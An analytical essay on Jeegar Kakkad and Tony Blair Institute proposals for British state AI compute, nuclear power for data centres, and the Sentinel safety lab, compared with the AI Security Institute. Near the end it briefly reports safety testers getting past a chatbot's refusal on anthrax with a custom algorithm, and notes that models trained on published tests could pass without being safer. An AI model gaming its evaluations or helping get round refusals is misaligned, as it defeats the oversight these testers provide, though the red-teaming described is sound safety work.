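# Jeegar Kakkad and the Tony Blair Institute's Proposals for State AI Capacity and Compute

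## Jeegar Kakkad and the reports he co-wrote

Jeegar Kakkad is an economist who works on industrial and technology policy in the United Kingdom. He worked for industry bodies before joining the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), where he co-wrote reports including a February 2023 plan to rebuild the British state around science and technology and a December 2024 paper on nuclear power for artificial intelligence (AI). Both are part of a larger programme in which the institute has urged Britain to build public computing power and the electricity supply to run it, set up a national AI safety laboratory called Sentinel, and use AI throughout public services.

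The institute is a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders around the world on strategy, policy and delivery, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. Tony Blair, Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, is its executive chairman. Its New National Purpose series, which began in February 2023, is published under the names of Blair and William Hague, who once led the Conservative opposition against him. In *S&T*, a post announcing the first report, James Phillips likened the pairing to Barack Obama and Mitt Romney publishing a programme together. Blair and Hague (2025) write in *The New AI Action Plan* that they "authored" the series. Their teams did much of the drafting, however, so readers have to check each report to find out what Kakkad himself proposed.

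### Career and authorship

Before TBI, Kakkad was chief economist and director of policy at ADS, the trade body for Britain's aerospace and defence companies. He held both titles when he interviewed the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia in the United States for ADS's *The Politicisation of Aerospace*. He also appears to have worked at the Brookings Institution in Washington, the Social Market Foundation in London, the manufacturers' organisation Make UK and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. His dates and job titles there are hard to establish.

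Kakkad was director of policy at TBI in May 2023, according to the institute's press release *Investing in the Future* (2023). By February 2025 he was a senior manager there, according to *Revitalizing Nuclear* (2025), a blog post from the centre-left American think tank Third Way. He may have moved since. Jakob Mökander held the similar-sounding post of director of science and technology policy, and gave evidence under that title in March 2025 for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Financing and Scaling UK science and technology* (2025).

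The February 2023 report has no staff byline. The evidence that Kakkad co-wrote it comes from his colleague Phillips, who calls himself a co-author and names six others from the two politicians' teams, including Kakkad. Phillips is a good source because he was one of the writers, but his account doesn't show who wrote which passage.

The second report in the series, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), covers AI and came out in June 2023. Its title page does name staff, listing four authors and seven contributors, but Kakkad is not among them. All four authors had worked on the February report, so it is easy to confuse the two teams. Sentinel comes from the June report and should be credited to those four authors, not to Kakkad.

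Kakkad also wrote a May 2023 paper on pension funds with Michael Tory, of the advisory firm Ondra Partners, and the former banker Martin Madsen. He was one of eleven contributors, not an author, to the paper on government use of AI by Iosad (2024), in *Governing in the Age of AI*, which TBI published jointly with the British AI company Faculty. His role, if any, in the later papers of that series and in the institute's July 2025 paper on infrastructure is not established, so it is safest to credit those to the institute. TBI and Third Way produced the nuclear paper jointly, and Kakkad was one of seven people who signed the think tank's post presenting it.

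### The diagnosis of decline

*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) starts from the UK's almost fifteen years of stagnant productivity, which have left real incomes flat or falling. Taxes keep rising while public services struggle to meet demand at an acceptable cost and quality. About 2.5 million working-age adults are out of the labour force because of sickness.

Kakkad and his co-authors attributed much of this to Britain's failure to profit from technology. Technology companies made up less than 5 per cent of the value of the British stock market, against 11 per cent in Germany and almost a third in the United States. Britain had produced more start-ups worth over $1 billion since 2016 than France or Germany, but it was bad at keeping them. Overseas investors accounted for 44 per cent of all sales and flotations of British technology companies between 2011 and 2021, and for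 61 per cent where the company had already taken foreign money.

Kakkad and his co-authors put AI first among the technologies they expected to shape the coming decades, ahead of biotechnology and climate technology. Their case for urgency depended on compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. According to Blair and Hague, the compute needed to train the most capable models had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010 and was doubling every five to six months. These figures do not quite agree, since thirteen years of doubling at that pace gives a factor between about 70 million and 2.5 billion. Even so, growth on this scale meant that universities could no longer afford to work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, while a few private companies, most of them American, could. Kakkad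 and his co-authors thought it dangerous for Britain to depend entirely on such suppliers. They wanted the government to control its own AI systems and to build them on sovereign compute, which is computing capacity that a state owns or controls and can direct to its own purposes.

Foreign buyers step in partly because British savers do not, and Kakkad is most closely associated with this part of the argument. Britain had the world's second-largest pensions market, but it consisted of thousands of small funds that mostly bought bonds. British shares made up half of their assets in 2000 but only 4 per cent in 2021. Blair and Hague proposed cutting the number of company schemes that promise a fixed pension from more than 5,000 to 100 or fewer. To do this, they would limit one tax exemption to funds above a certain size (£25 billion in the body of the report, £20 billion in its summary) that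 put a quarter of their money into British assets.

Three months later Kakkad, Tory and Madsen went further, proposing a £400 billion fund, "GB Savings One", with a mandate to invest £100 billion in British infrastructure and companies. It would grow out of the Pension Protection Fund, which takes over pension schemes when employers fail, and the 4,500 smallest company schemes could join voluntarily. In the Tony Blair Institute's press release, Kakkad said the reforms would "light a fire under the UK economy" and lift pensioners' returns from among the poorest in the industrialised world to among the best.

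It is doubtful that one fund can do both. The February report's main evidence is Canada's state pension fund, which earned 10.8 per cent a year over a decade, compared with 6.2 per cent for private British schemes. But the Canadian fund invests well beyond Canada, and the report itself cites the £300 million it put into a single British company in 2021. Its record supports having large funds that hold fewer bonds, but offers little support for telling a fund to keep a quarter of its money at home.

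### The strategic state

The authors argue that money alone would not be enough because the government could not spend it well. They propose what they call the strategic state, a government reorganised around science and technology. In their account, private firms had used software to make their services cheaper and faster, while public services had become more expensive and slower. They argue that a state using the same tools could be smaller and still do its job better. They saw Whitehall, the British central government, as an obstacle because it relied on generalist officials, hired slowly, and had many points at which somebody could block a decision.

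Blair and Hague offer as proof the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team under the biotechnology investor Kate Bingham that secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. It placed orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and accepted that some would fail. It could do this only because ministers had exempted it from the usual processes, which they left unchanged after the emergency. Blair and Hague want the same exemption to apply routinely to science and technology.

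One success is weak evidence for such a general rule. The taskforce had a single product to buy, anyone could measure the result, and nobody was going to object to the price during a pandemic. Most of what the strategic state would do, such as improving how schools teach or how departments handle data, has none of these features.

The authors criticise the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, most harshly. They accuse it of "policymaking by accountant" and cite figures suggesting that it had no dedicated science and technology staff, although it controlled research spending in detail. Trade coverage, such as Computer Weekly's *Blair and Hague call for a remade strategic state*, highlighted this criticism. The authors would give the main research funders budgets lasting seven to ten years instead of one. They would sharply cut back the value-for-money tests that the Treasury designed for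 roads and hospitals, and have scientific experts, some from abroad, judge whether a programme had worked. They mention splitting the Treasury as an option but do not commit to it.

The authors welcomed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak's government had just created, but thought a single department could not get the others to act. They proposed that a new unit spanning the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office direct much of the government's science policy, modelled on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would write one research strategy for the whole government, prepare the prime minister's meetings on science and use the prime minister's authority to remove obstacles. An earlier attempt to set up such a unit, in 2021, had apparently stalled. The authors also suggested that outside experts could become "executive ministers"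 who would run programmes directly and answer to Parliament without the usual appointment to the House of Lords.

The authors complain that research funding favours senior scientists and safe ideas, but experts already decide how most of that funding is allocated. Having experts evaluate programmes as well, with fewer outside auditors, could entrench that preference, a problem the authors only half address. Foreign reviewers would help a little, since they have less at stake in Britain.

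### The Advanced Procurement Agency

The most original of the institutional proposals is the Advanced Procurement Agency, which would buy new technology for public services before it was ready for general use. The reasoning draws on American history. The United States government bought early semiconductors in the 1960s and reusable rocket launches in the 2010s, giving young industries their first reliable customer. British public bodies also buy on a vast scale, but their procedures suit established suppliers, and a start-up with an untested product has little chance of winning a contract.

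The agency would work on a small scale and expect many failures. Each of its programme managers would cover one area of public services, find and buy promising products, and test them in a real setting. Blair and Hague give the example of a manager who tries out advanced diagnostic screening in a single National Health Service trust, the local body that runs hospitals. If it succeeded, the manager would work with central government to spread it. Another manager might spend a term in one school testing AI tutors and assistants for teachers, and a third might give AI writing tools to the policy advisers of one department. The agency would then promote whatever worked to other buyers. It would receive less than 2 per cent of the public procurement budget, but the report gives no cash figure for this limit.

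They draw a comparison with the American special forces, which try out inventions from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, before the rest of the military adopts them. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a successful trial in one hospital does not oblige any other hospital to buy, and they say much more about running trials than about what happens afterwards. They suggest prizes for public bodies that adopt new technology well, and published lists of problems that departments would like start-ups to solve. Neither gives a hospital the money or staff to change how it works. Still, the idea would cost little to test, and Blair and Hague repeated it four months later in their foreword to Macon-Cooney and colleagues.

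### Research money and new laboratories

The authors set a target for Britain to lead comparable nations within five years in public research spending as a share of national income. Britain had been near the bottom for almost forty years. Recent increases looked better than they were, because £6 billion of the extra money in that Parliament replaced European Union research funding and another £6 billion went to defence.

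Cost is a serious objection in a country with stagnant growth and rising taxes. Blair and Hague reply that research is a small part of public spending, so a large increase would barely alter the national debt, and that it would probably pay for itself. They say every £1 of public research money brings in £2.50 of private money, but they add that the effect takes time and appears across the whole economy, not project by project.

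The reply is weaker than it sounds. Public and private research spending rise together, but that does not show how much private spending is caused by public spending, since countries with strong research companies may also have governments that like to fund research. Private research spending is also not tax revenue, so the Treasury would have to wait for any growth that followed. The report also says that the hidden costs of falling behind are much higher than the costs of acting, but it does not estimate them. Elsewhere it suggests spending more as the economy improves and increases become affordable, which fits poorly with a five-year deadline. The target may still be right, but a finance minister could reasonably ask for better numbers.

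Part of the new money would go to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a young British funder that copies DARPA by giving individual programme managers wide freedom to back risky research. Its budget averaged £200 million a year, about a twentieth of DARPA's. The report calls for a much larger budget but does not name a sum.

They also propose a network of "Lovelace Disruptive Innovation Laboratories", named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. Britain does an unusually large share of its research in universities, where academics compete for short grants within their own disciplines. The new laboratories would give scientists and engineers long-term core funding to work together on technologies that are not yet ready for companies to sell. The models for them include Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, and Google DeepMind. A royal charter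 and legislation would protect their independence from later governments. That protection matters because, by their account, the five-yearly progress report of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, one of the country's most admired research institutes, grew from five pages to 2,000.

Phillips asks readers to treat the recommendations as a package because they depend on one another. For example, companies in Cambridge wanted around a million square feet of laboratory space at the time and could find only 10,000, so a bigger research budget would have been limited by a shortage of buildings. The report's planning proposals would have the government approve critical infrastructure within six months and create an even faster route for research facilities.

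## Building public computing power and the electricity to run it

In November 2022 Britain had 1.3 per cent of the combined computing power of the Top 500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Finland and Italy each had more, and the United States and China together had over half. Blair and Hague used the figure in February 2023 to argue for sovereign general-purpose AI systems, which they wanted to underpin a large part of public services.

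The ranking is only a rough guide to the computing power a country can use, because owners choose whether to enter their machines and most commercial data centres are not listed. It is good evidence that British researchers lacked large computers, but much weaker evidence that the state needed to build its own AI systems.

In their June 2023 report for Blair and Hague, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and two colleagues said they thought a recent government review had proposed too little computing power. The review had recommended an exascale computer, able to perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026, and a pool of 3,000 AI chips for researchers, called the AI Research Resource. The four estimated that 3,000 chips was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model, and that the exascale computer would let the entire British state train roughly one model the size of GPT-4,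 four years after OpenAI did. They asked for 30,000 chips and for exascale capacity within a year, rented if necessary.

They proposed tiered access to the public pool, an idea they took from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The more computing power an applicant wanted, the more outside scrutiny they would have to accept and the more proof of responsible use they would have to give. On its own this would miss the companies that train the largest models, because they have their own chips and don't need the government's. Two other proposals come closer to covering these companies. Firms that rent out very large amounts of compute would check who their customers were, as banks do, and laboratories would report any training run as large as GPT-4's. But under the proposal laboratories would be "required or encouraged" to report, which leaves open whether reporting would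 be mandatory.

### The growth arithmetic

The four authors assumed roughly the same doubling time for frontier training compute as the February report, about six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. If Britain had installed all 30,000 chips, enough to match OpenAI's existing model, on the day the report came out, by early 2025 it would have had a tenth of the compute required at the frontier.

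The Labour government's later target has the same problem. In January 2025 it committed £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource at least 20-fold by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). Six months later the Tony Blair Institute cited growth in frontier training compute of 4.5 times a year. At that rate, frontier compute grows about 20-fold in two years and more than 1,800-fold in five, so Britain could meet its 20-fold target and still end up about 90 times further behind than when it started.

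A country that buys a large computer every few years therefore cannot keep up with the frontier. Cheaper chips don't change this, since the companies buy them too.

However, the arithmetic has very little bearing on research or public services. A biologist training a protein model and a hospital using an existing model to read scans do not need more chips just because a company has trained a larger chatbot. The cost of a fixed task falls over time. Macon-Cooney and colleagues themselves calculated that if chips doubled in performance every two years, training a given model would be 32 times cheaper after a decade.

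These users' demand for computing power depends on how many of them there are and how much they want to do. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, describes a forecast that the consultancy Technopolis made for the government. It predicts that British demand will rise about 30-fold, from between 33 and 40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. A 20-fold increase by 2030 looks roughly proportionate to that growth.

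I would not lean on the totals, though.

The chip is Nvidia's H100, and 1.1 trillion hours equals about 125 million of them running for a year. At 700 watts each, they would draw almost 90 gigawatts (GW), about fifteen times the data-centre capacity the government expects the country to need in 2030. Newer chips do more work per watt, but probably not enough to close that gap.

### Nuclear power for data centres

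Kakkad and his co-authors addressed electricity supply in the Tony Blair Institute's *Revitalising Nuclear* (December 2024). Ten years earlier, nearly all data centres had used less than 10 megawatts (MW), but by 2024 large ones used 100 MW or more. Data centre owners have spent heavily on chips and want them running day and night. Wind and solar farms depend on the weather, and lithium-ion batteries store power for hours rather than days. A nuclear reactor runs more or less constantly, which is why Microsoft agreed to pay to reopen one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

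Kakkad and his co-authors wanted Britain to build small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 300 MW each and are designed to be built in factories. Most SMR companies have to sell eight to ten units before production becomes economical. The government could not afford that many, so they proposed pooling demand through a Mankala, a kind of company found in Finland. Large electricity users jointly own the company, which borrows money to build power stations and pays no dividends. Each owner covers its share of the fixed costs, including the debt, and in return buys the same share of the electricity at cost. In the British version, the owners would be a large cloud-computing firm and GB Energy, the state energy company.

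The aim was to spare households the costs they would face under the funding model that ministers were considering for SMRs, in which consumers start paying before a station produces any electricity and also pay for overruns. But taxpayers own GB Energy, so the public would still carry part of the risk. It is also unclear why a cloud company would share the overruns on an untested design when it could build its data centre in a country with surplus power.

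The rest of the plan dealt with approving new reactors. Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, uses a French design that needed 7,000 changes to satisfy British rules, which will add 35 per cent more steel. Kakkad and his co-authors wanted British regulators to recognise designs approved by trusted foreign regulators, such as those in the United States, Canada, France and South Korea. They would still review each design but would have to justify any change. If a reactor resembled one already licensed, regulators and planners would have two years to approve its construction.

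Building the same design repeatedly is probably the best hope of making reactors cheaper, so recognising foreign approvals makes sense. The two-year limit might achieve less, because it starts only with the application. The planning decision on Sizewell C, in Suffolk, took just over two years, but it followed seven and a half years of preparation, which the limit would not shorten. The proposal to assess the environment of a whole zone in advance might save more time, since Sizewell C's own assessment ran to 44,000 pages.

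They also compared the land that each technology needs, putting a 500 MW solar farm at more than 2,000 acres and 500 MW of SMRs at about 10, a ratio of 200 to one. This understates their case because it compares maximum output, and they give the average output of British solar as only 10 to 12 per cent of the maximum. On their figures, matching reactors that run constantly at 500 MW would take between 4,200 and 5,000 MW of panels on about 17,000 to 20,000 acres, which is 1,700 to 2,000 times as much land as the reactors need.

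Even so, land is a weak reason to choose nuclear power. The grid can bring a British data centre electricity from offshore wind farms and elsewhere, so it would not need solar panels next door. Reactors have siting problems too, because rules keep them away from dense populations. The authors wanted to relax those rules so that SMRs could serve the data centres around Slough, west of London.

Critics of nuclear power object mainly to its cost and delays, and the report contains a good deal of evidence of both. Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C will cost about twice as much per megawatt as British stations built before 1995. Kakkad and his co-authors blame regulation and the lack of a steady series of projects. But they also mention large overruns in France and the United States, which have different regulators, so British rules can't be the whole explanation. They are inconsistent about SMRs,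 writing that recent advances have made smaller reactors more efficient to build, and later that SMRs could cost more per megawatt than large ones.

They answer that the usual measure, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life, leaves out the value of power that is always available. They cite American government modelling in which a Californian system that included nuclear cost 37 per cent less than one with only renewables and storage. Their criticism of the measure is fair, though California's weather and grid differ from Britain's.

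Kakkad and his co-authors have no such answer on timing. They concede that SMRs are unlikely to be running by 2030, and the government's own competition to choose a design was aiming for the mid-2030s. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, published in July 2025, put new nuclear power five to ten years away and suggested building data centres beside existing gas plants in the meantime. It also accepted that some data centres could tolerate interruptions in return for a faster grid connection. If they can, the case for constant power is weaker than Kakkad and his co-authors made it, because a data centre that can pause some of its work can make more use of wind.

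### From training models to using them

The July 2025 paper also changed the purpose of the computing power. Two years earlier, the Tony Blair Institute had measured Britain against OpenAI. It now argued that Britain "cannot and should not try to compete" in training frontier models, because it lacked the money, land and energy, and should concentrate on using AI in hospitals, schools, defence and business.

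Using AI widely still takes a lot of capacity. Britain had about 1.8 GW, some 3 per cent of the world's total, and much of it was unsuitable for AI. The government's Compute Roadmap, published the same month, put the need at 6 GW or more by 2030. The institute set out three courses:

| Course | What it involves | The institute's view |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rollout | Leave construction to the market | Britain would depend on other countries' data centres |
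| Accelerated diversification | 3 to 5 GW within a decade, from about ten new AI data centres | Recommended; needs little public money |
| "Shoot for the moon" | 15 to 30 GW within five years, for over £40 billion | The only way to train frontier models, but unaffordable |

The recommended course falls short of the 6 GW the institute cites, and even that smaller amount may be hard to build. Industrial electricity costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, a grid connection can take a decade, and the national system operator was planning for far less demand from data centres than the Compute Roadmap predicted.

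Most of this would not be sovereign compute, since private companies would own the data centres and decide who used them. The data centres would be subject to British law because they are in Britain, but a minister could not give a hospital use of their chips in an emergency unless the government had secured that right by contract or owned some of the machines itself.

In January 2026 the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* went further and argued that no country can be fully self-sufficient. Even the United States and China, which control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, rely on international supply chains. The paper offers governments three positions, "Control, Steer, Depend", and lets them choose a different one for each area, such as chips, energy, data or models. A government controls what it considers too important to leave to others, as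 Japan does with its national supercomputer. It steers systems it does not own through regulation or its buying power. Otherwise it depends on foreign suppliers, preferably under negotiated terms such as a share in developing the technology.

This is more realistic than the 2023 hope that Britain would build its own general-purpose systems. Its weakness is that a government can claim sovereignty under almost any arrangement by saying it chose that arrangement. A state that rents all its AI from one American company could call this managed dependence. It would be more useful to test whether the state could keep essential services running if the supplier withdrew. The institute asks governments to keep a fallback for that case but leaves them to work out how large it should be.

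### What Britain has built

The £250 million first stage of the AI Research Resource paid for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, the larger, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, more than the 3,000 originally planned but far fewer than the 30,000 that Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted, although each chip is faster than those OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Salmon reports that London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the machines for the government, called the speed of their construction "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities had used them for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of users said the machines had led to innovations or new products or services. Capacity met demand during the period studied but has since begun to look tight. In the Top 500, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

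The exascale machine has fared much worse. Rishi Sunak's government chose Edinburgh as the site in 2023. Labour shelved the £800 million project in August 2024, soon after taking office, saying the previous government had never set aside the money. It revived plans for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh in June 2025. Procurement began in July 2026, and the university's supercomputing centre, EPCC (2026), expects to name a supplier in early 2027 and open the service in early 2028. Builders had completed the frame of the new computer room by September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

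Macon-Cooney and colleagues had thought 2026 was too late. The delay also leaves a gap, because the previous national machine, ARCHER2, closed in November 2026. EPCC's director calls the decision to close it inexplicable. His one consolation is that researchers have had time to adapt their software to the new kind of chip. The new computer will have 24 MW of power available, or 0.4 per cent of the 6 GW in the Compute Roadmap.

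The government later added more money through its AI Hardware Plan of June 2026, which included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026). Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a sovereign compute strategy the same month, as Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported.

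The Sovereign AI Unit, which began inside the science department in 2025, has become a state venture fund called the UK Sovereign AI Fund. It has £500 million to invest in British AI start-ups and offers them up to a million hours of chip time, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year. That is valuable to a young company but far too little to train a frontier model. In November 2026 the fund backed Fractile, a British designer of AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The unit has moved far from the sovereign general-purpose systems that Blair and Hague first asked for.

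### Should the state own computers at all?

The best argument against sovereign compute is that it costs a lot and delivers little independence. Isambard-AI runs on American chips, so Britain would still need American permission to replace or enlarge it. Public machines age quickly, as the rankings show, and British electricity makes them expensive to run. Renting may also get cheaper. The institute's own July 2025 paper quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicting "an overbuild" of computing capacity. On this view, the government should rent what it needs and spend the savings on people who know how to use it.

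The Tony Blair Institute replies that some data, such as health and national security records, are too sensitive to send abroad, and that friendly countries might put their own users first in a shortage. It adds that Britain will have little say over international AI rules without its own computers, and should prepare for the possibility of much more capable AI.

The point about shortages is the strongest, because a computer already installed in Bristol will keep working if a foreign government stops the sale of new chips, giving ministers time to find alternatives. This justifies a reserve of computing power for services that cannot stop. Sensitive data is a weaker reason for public ownership, because a private data centre in Britain under a strict contract could often hold it.

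There is also an economic case for public research compute. Salmon reports that one study's central estimate of the return on public spending on AI compute was £6 for every £1. The department responsible for the programme commissioned the study, and much of the benefit lies in the future. But universities rely on national machines for just under a third of their computing, and many could not afford the same amount at commercial prices.

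Capacity is now tight partly because start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI fund use the same machines as the universities. Ministers will have to decide who gets priority, and tiered access does not help them because it sorts applicants by risk rather than by the value of their work. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee has opened an inquiry into whether government policy can provide enough computing power for businesses and researchers, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

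## Sentinel, the proposed national laboratory for AI safety

Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth wrote the June 2023 report on AI for Blair and Hague. It extended the programme that Kakkad and his co-authors had started in February. The main new institution it proposed was a national laboratory to research and test safe AI, with the placeholder name Sentinel.

The argument for Sentinel starts from a lack of expertise in government. Few people could build a frontier model, and most of them worked for private companies. According to the four authors, official advisers had overlooked the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and the large language models built on it until ChatGPT made headlines. Recent AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, had barely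 mentioned such models. The authors blamed scientific fashion. Neural networks, the technique behind these systems, had been out of favour until about 2013, particularly in Britain, so the senior professors ministers consulted were often not close to the newest work.

Britain had Google DeepMind, but an American company owned it. Times Higher Education cited an analysis in which DeepMind accounted for the vast majority of the top AI papers by researchers in Britain in 2020. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought this left the country too dependent on one firm. They also doubted that companies would keep behaving responsibly without intervention, because competition rewards speed over safety and a company that controlled advanced AI could become more powerful than the state.

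Their first remedy is in tension with that worry. They wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, its panel of outside advisers, and give more weight to the leading technology companies. Those companies had understood language models better than the professors had, but they also have a large stake in how governments regulate them. The authors recognised this, and wanted a public laboratory partly because it could give ministers advice free of commercial interests. Until it existed, though, ministers would have relied on the companies even more.

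### What Sentinel would do

Sentinel would concentrate on the most capable existing models. Its researchers would study how these models work internally, test them for dangerous abilities and develop ways to control or contain them. They would have to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train a later model on a published test, and the model might then pass without being any safer.

Sentinel would also advise Britain and its partners on where the technology was heading. It might, for example, assess whether superintelligent AI was likely within two years, and help coordinate a slowdown. The proposal did not explain how anyone would make such a forecast.

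Sentinel would also look for alternatives to large language models. Companies were investing in whatever sold best, so the report proposed that the state fund algorithms that were easier to interpret and control, and that might perform as well if scaled up. But Sentinel was not supposed to advance the frontier unless safety improved too, and it would be hard to show that a safer design could match the best models without training one at a similar scale. Even the extra computing power that the report called for elsewhere would probably not have been enough for that.

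Sentinel would need access to companies' models to test them. The paper suggested that companies might pledge to hand over their code and other details, and that this could become a legal requirement if enough countries agreed. In return, Sentinel could offer them public data for training. International legislation might eventually make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Participating governments could also refuse to buy highly capable models that Sentinel had not evaluated. This last idea is the most practical, since a government can set conditions on its own purchases without waiting for a treaty, but companies could still sell untested models to other buyers.

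The paper set out several red lines and predicted that Sentinel would fail if the government crossed them. The laboratory needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide. The paper argued that it would be better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter internationally. Sentinel would have the same freedoms as ARIA, by legislation if necessary, and a technical expert, such as the head of a leading company laboratory, would run it. The paper proposed no pay scale, but its comparison with DeepMind, which had spent most of its money on salaries and computing, clearly implied pay well above normal civil-service rates. Sentinel would also need tight security, both to stop hostile states stealing models and to contain any dangerous ones.

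### Why join research to regulation?

An aviation regulator can write a test for a wing because engineers know why wings fail. Nobody understands AI models that well, and researchers keep finding new abilities in models that are already in use. Macon-Cooney and colleagues therefore concluded that "regulation is research; research is regulation". A regulator without researchers would not know what to test for, and any rules it wrote would soon be out of date.

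Sentinel was meant to be the "brain" of a regulator. It would work out which tests and safeguards were worth having, and advise a British AI regulator that the government would set up alongside it in the medium term. It would start as a British project and invite allies to join, without charging them a premium or using membership as leverage in other negotiations, as the European Union had done to Britain and Switzerland over its research programme. Within five years it was supposed to take on the work of an international regulator.

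The institute's paper compared Sentinel to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency. CERN does research and has no power over anyone, while the agency's inspectors work under treaties. They track nuclear material, which is scarce and hard to make, whereas model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are easy to copy. A single body doing both research and enforcement would also have to judge companies that it relied on for models and recruits. The paper was right that regulators need technical knowledge, but it could have proposed keeping the research in one organisation and the power to punish in another.

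### The Taskforce and the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government had already set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million and modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Macon-Cooney and colleagues welcomed it but wanted it to have more money, exemption from normal Whitehall and Treasury processes, and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister. Times Higher Education's report on the launch described the Taskforce as already reporting to the prime minister, so ministers may have settled that last point beforehand.

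The paper gave the Taskforce two objectives, making AI safe and getting people to use it. A team with both objectives has a reason to go easy on the products it promotes. The paper also proposed that companies lend the Taskforce experts for a year at a time, under a code of conduct that was "not onerous", which would have made this conflict of interest worse.

The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Taskforce in November 2023, took on only the safety objective. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists its work as research, model evaluation and international coordination. This is close to the core of Sentinel, although the list does not include the search for alternatives to language models.

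AISI has much less money than its designers at the Tony Blair Institute would have wanted, if they can be called that at all.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year, about a fifteenth of the DeepMind budget that Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave as a guide. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even if AISI spent all the new money in one year, its budget for that year would be under a fifth of the DeepMind figure.

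AISI has done better on staffing, with more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, not the head of a frontier laboratory as the June report had suggested. Jade Leung, who formerly led OpenAI's governance team, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

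AISI's tests have found real weaknesses in AI models, which is evidence against the proposal's rule that a laboratory with this budget was not worth funding. A New York Times profile, published in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused to list the ingredients, they turned to a custom algorithm. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI, its American counterpart, which has about a sixth of the funding.

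Testing a model costs far less than building one, which is probably why AISI has managed on so little. That advantage may shrink. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

### Access without powers

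AISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to test models before release, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*. It has found serious flaws that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. But Transformer notes that AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw.

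Under this arrangement, companies may show more to a tester that cannot fine them, and AISI could start work without waiting for Parliament. But a company can withdraw when it has most to hide. AISI also has a reason to avoid offending the companies, since it would have little to test without them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

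AISI also lacks the legal protection proposed for Sentinel. It says its structure lets it "operate like a startup", but it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. The October 2026 funding package shows how close the government's roles of testing AI and promoting the industry have become. Alongside AISI's extra money, the Treasury announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government will contribute £100 million to the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI examines, though the lab is separate from AISI and the credits do not show that anyone has softened a test.

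A law requiring the largest developers to submit models for testing would deal with the problem of consent. Separating AISI from the department would reduce the conflict of interest, though AISI might lose some of its influence over ministers.

### International rules

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to seek agreement at several levels. All countries, including China, would sign a loose, non-binding statement of principles. A new United Nations framework would then cover the most urgent dangers, such as autonomous weapons and the use of AI in laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens. In the meantime, Britain would broadly follow American standards but let its companies volunteer for assessment under European ones so that they could export.

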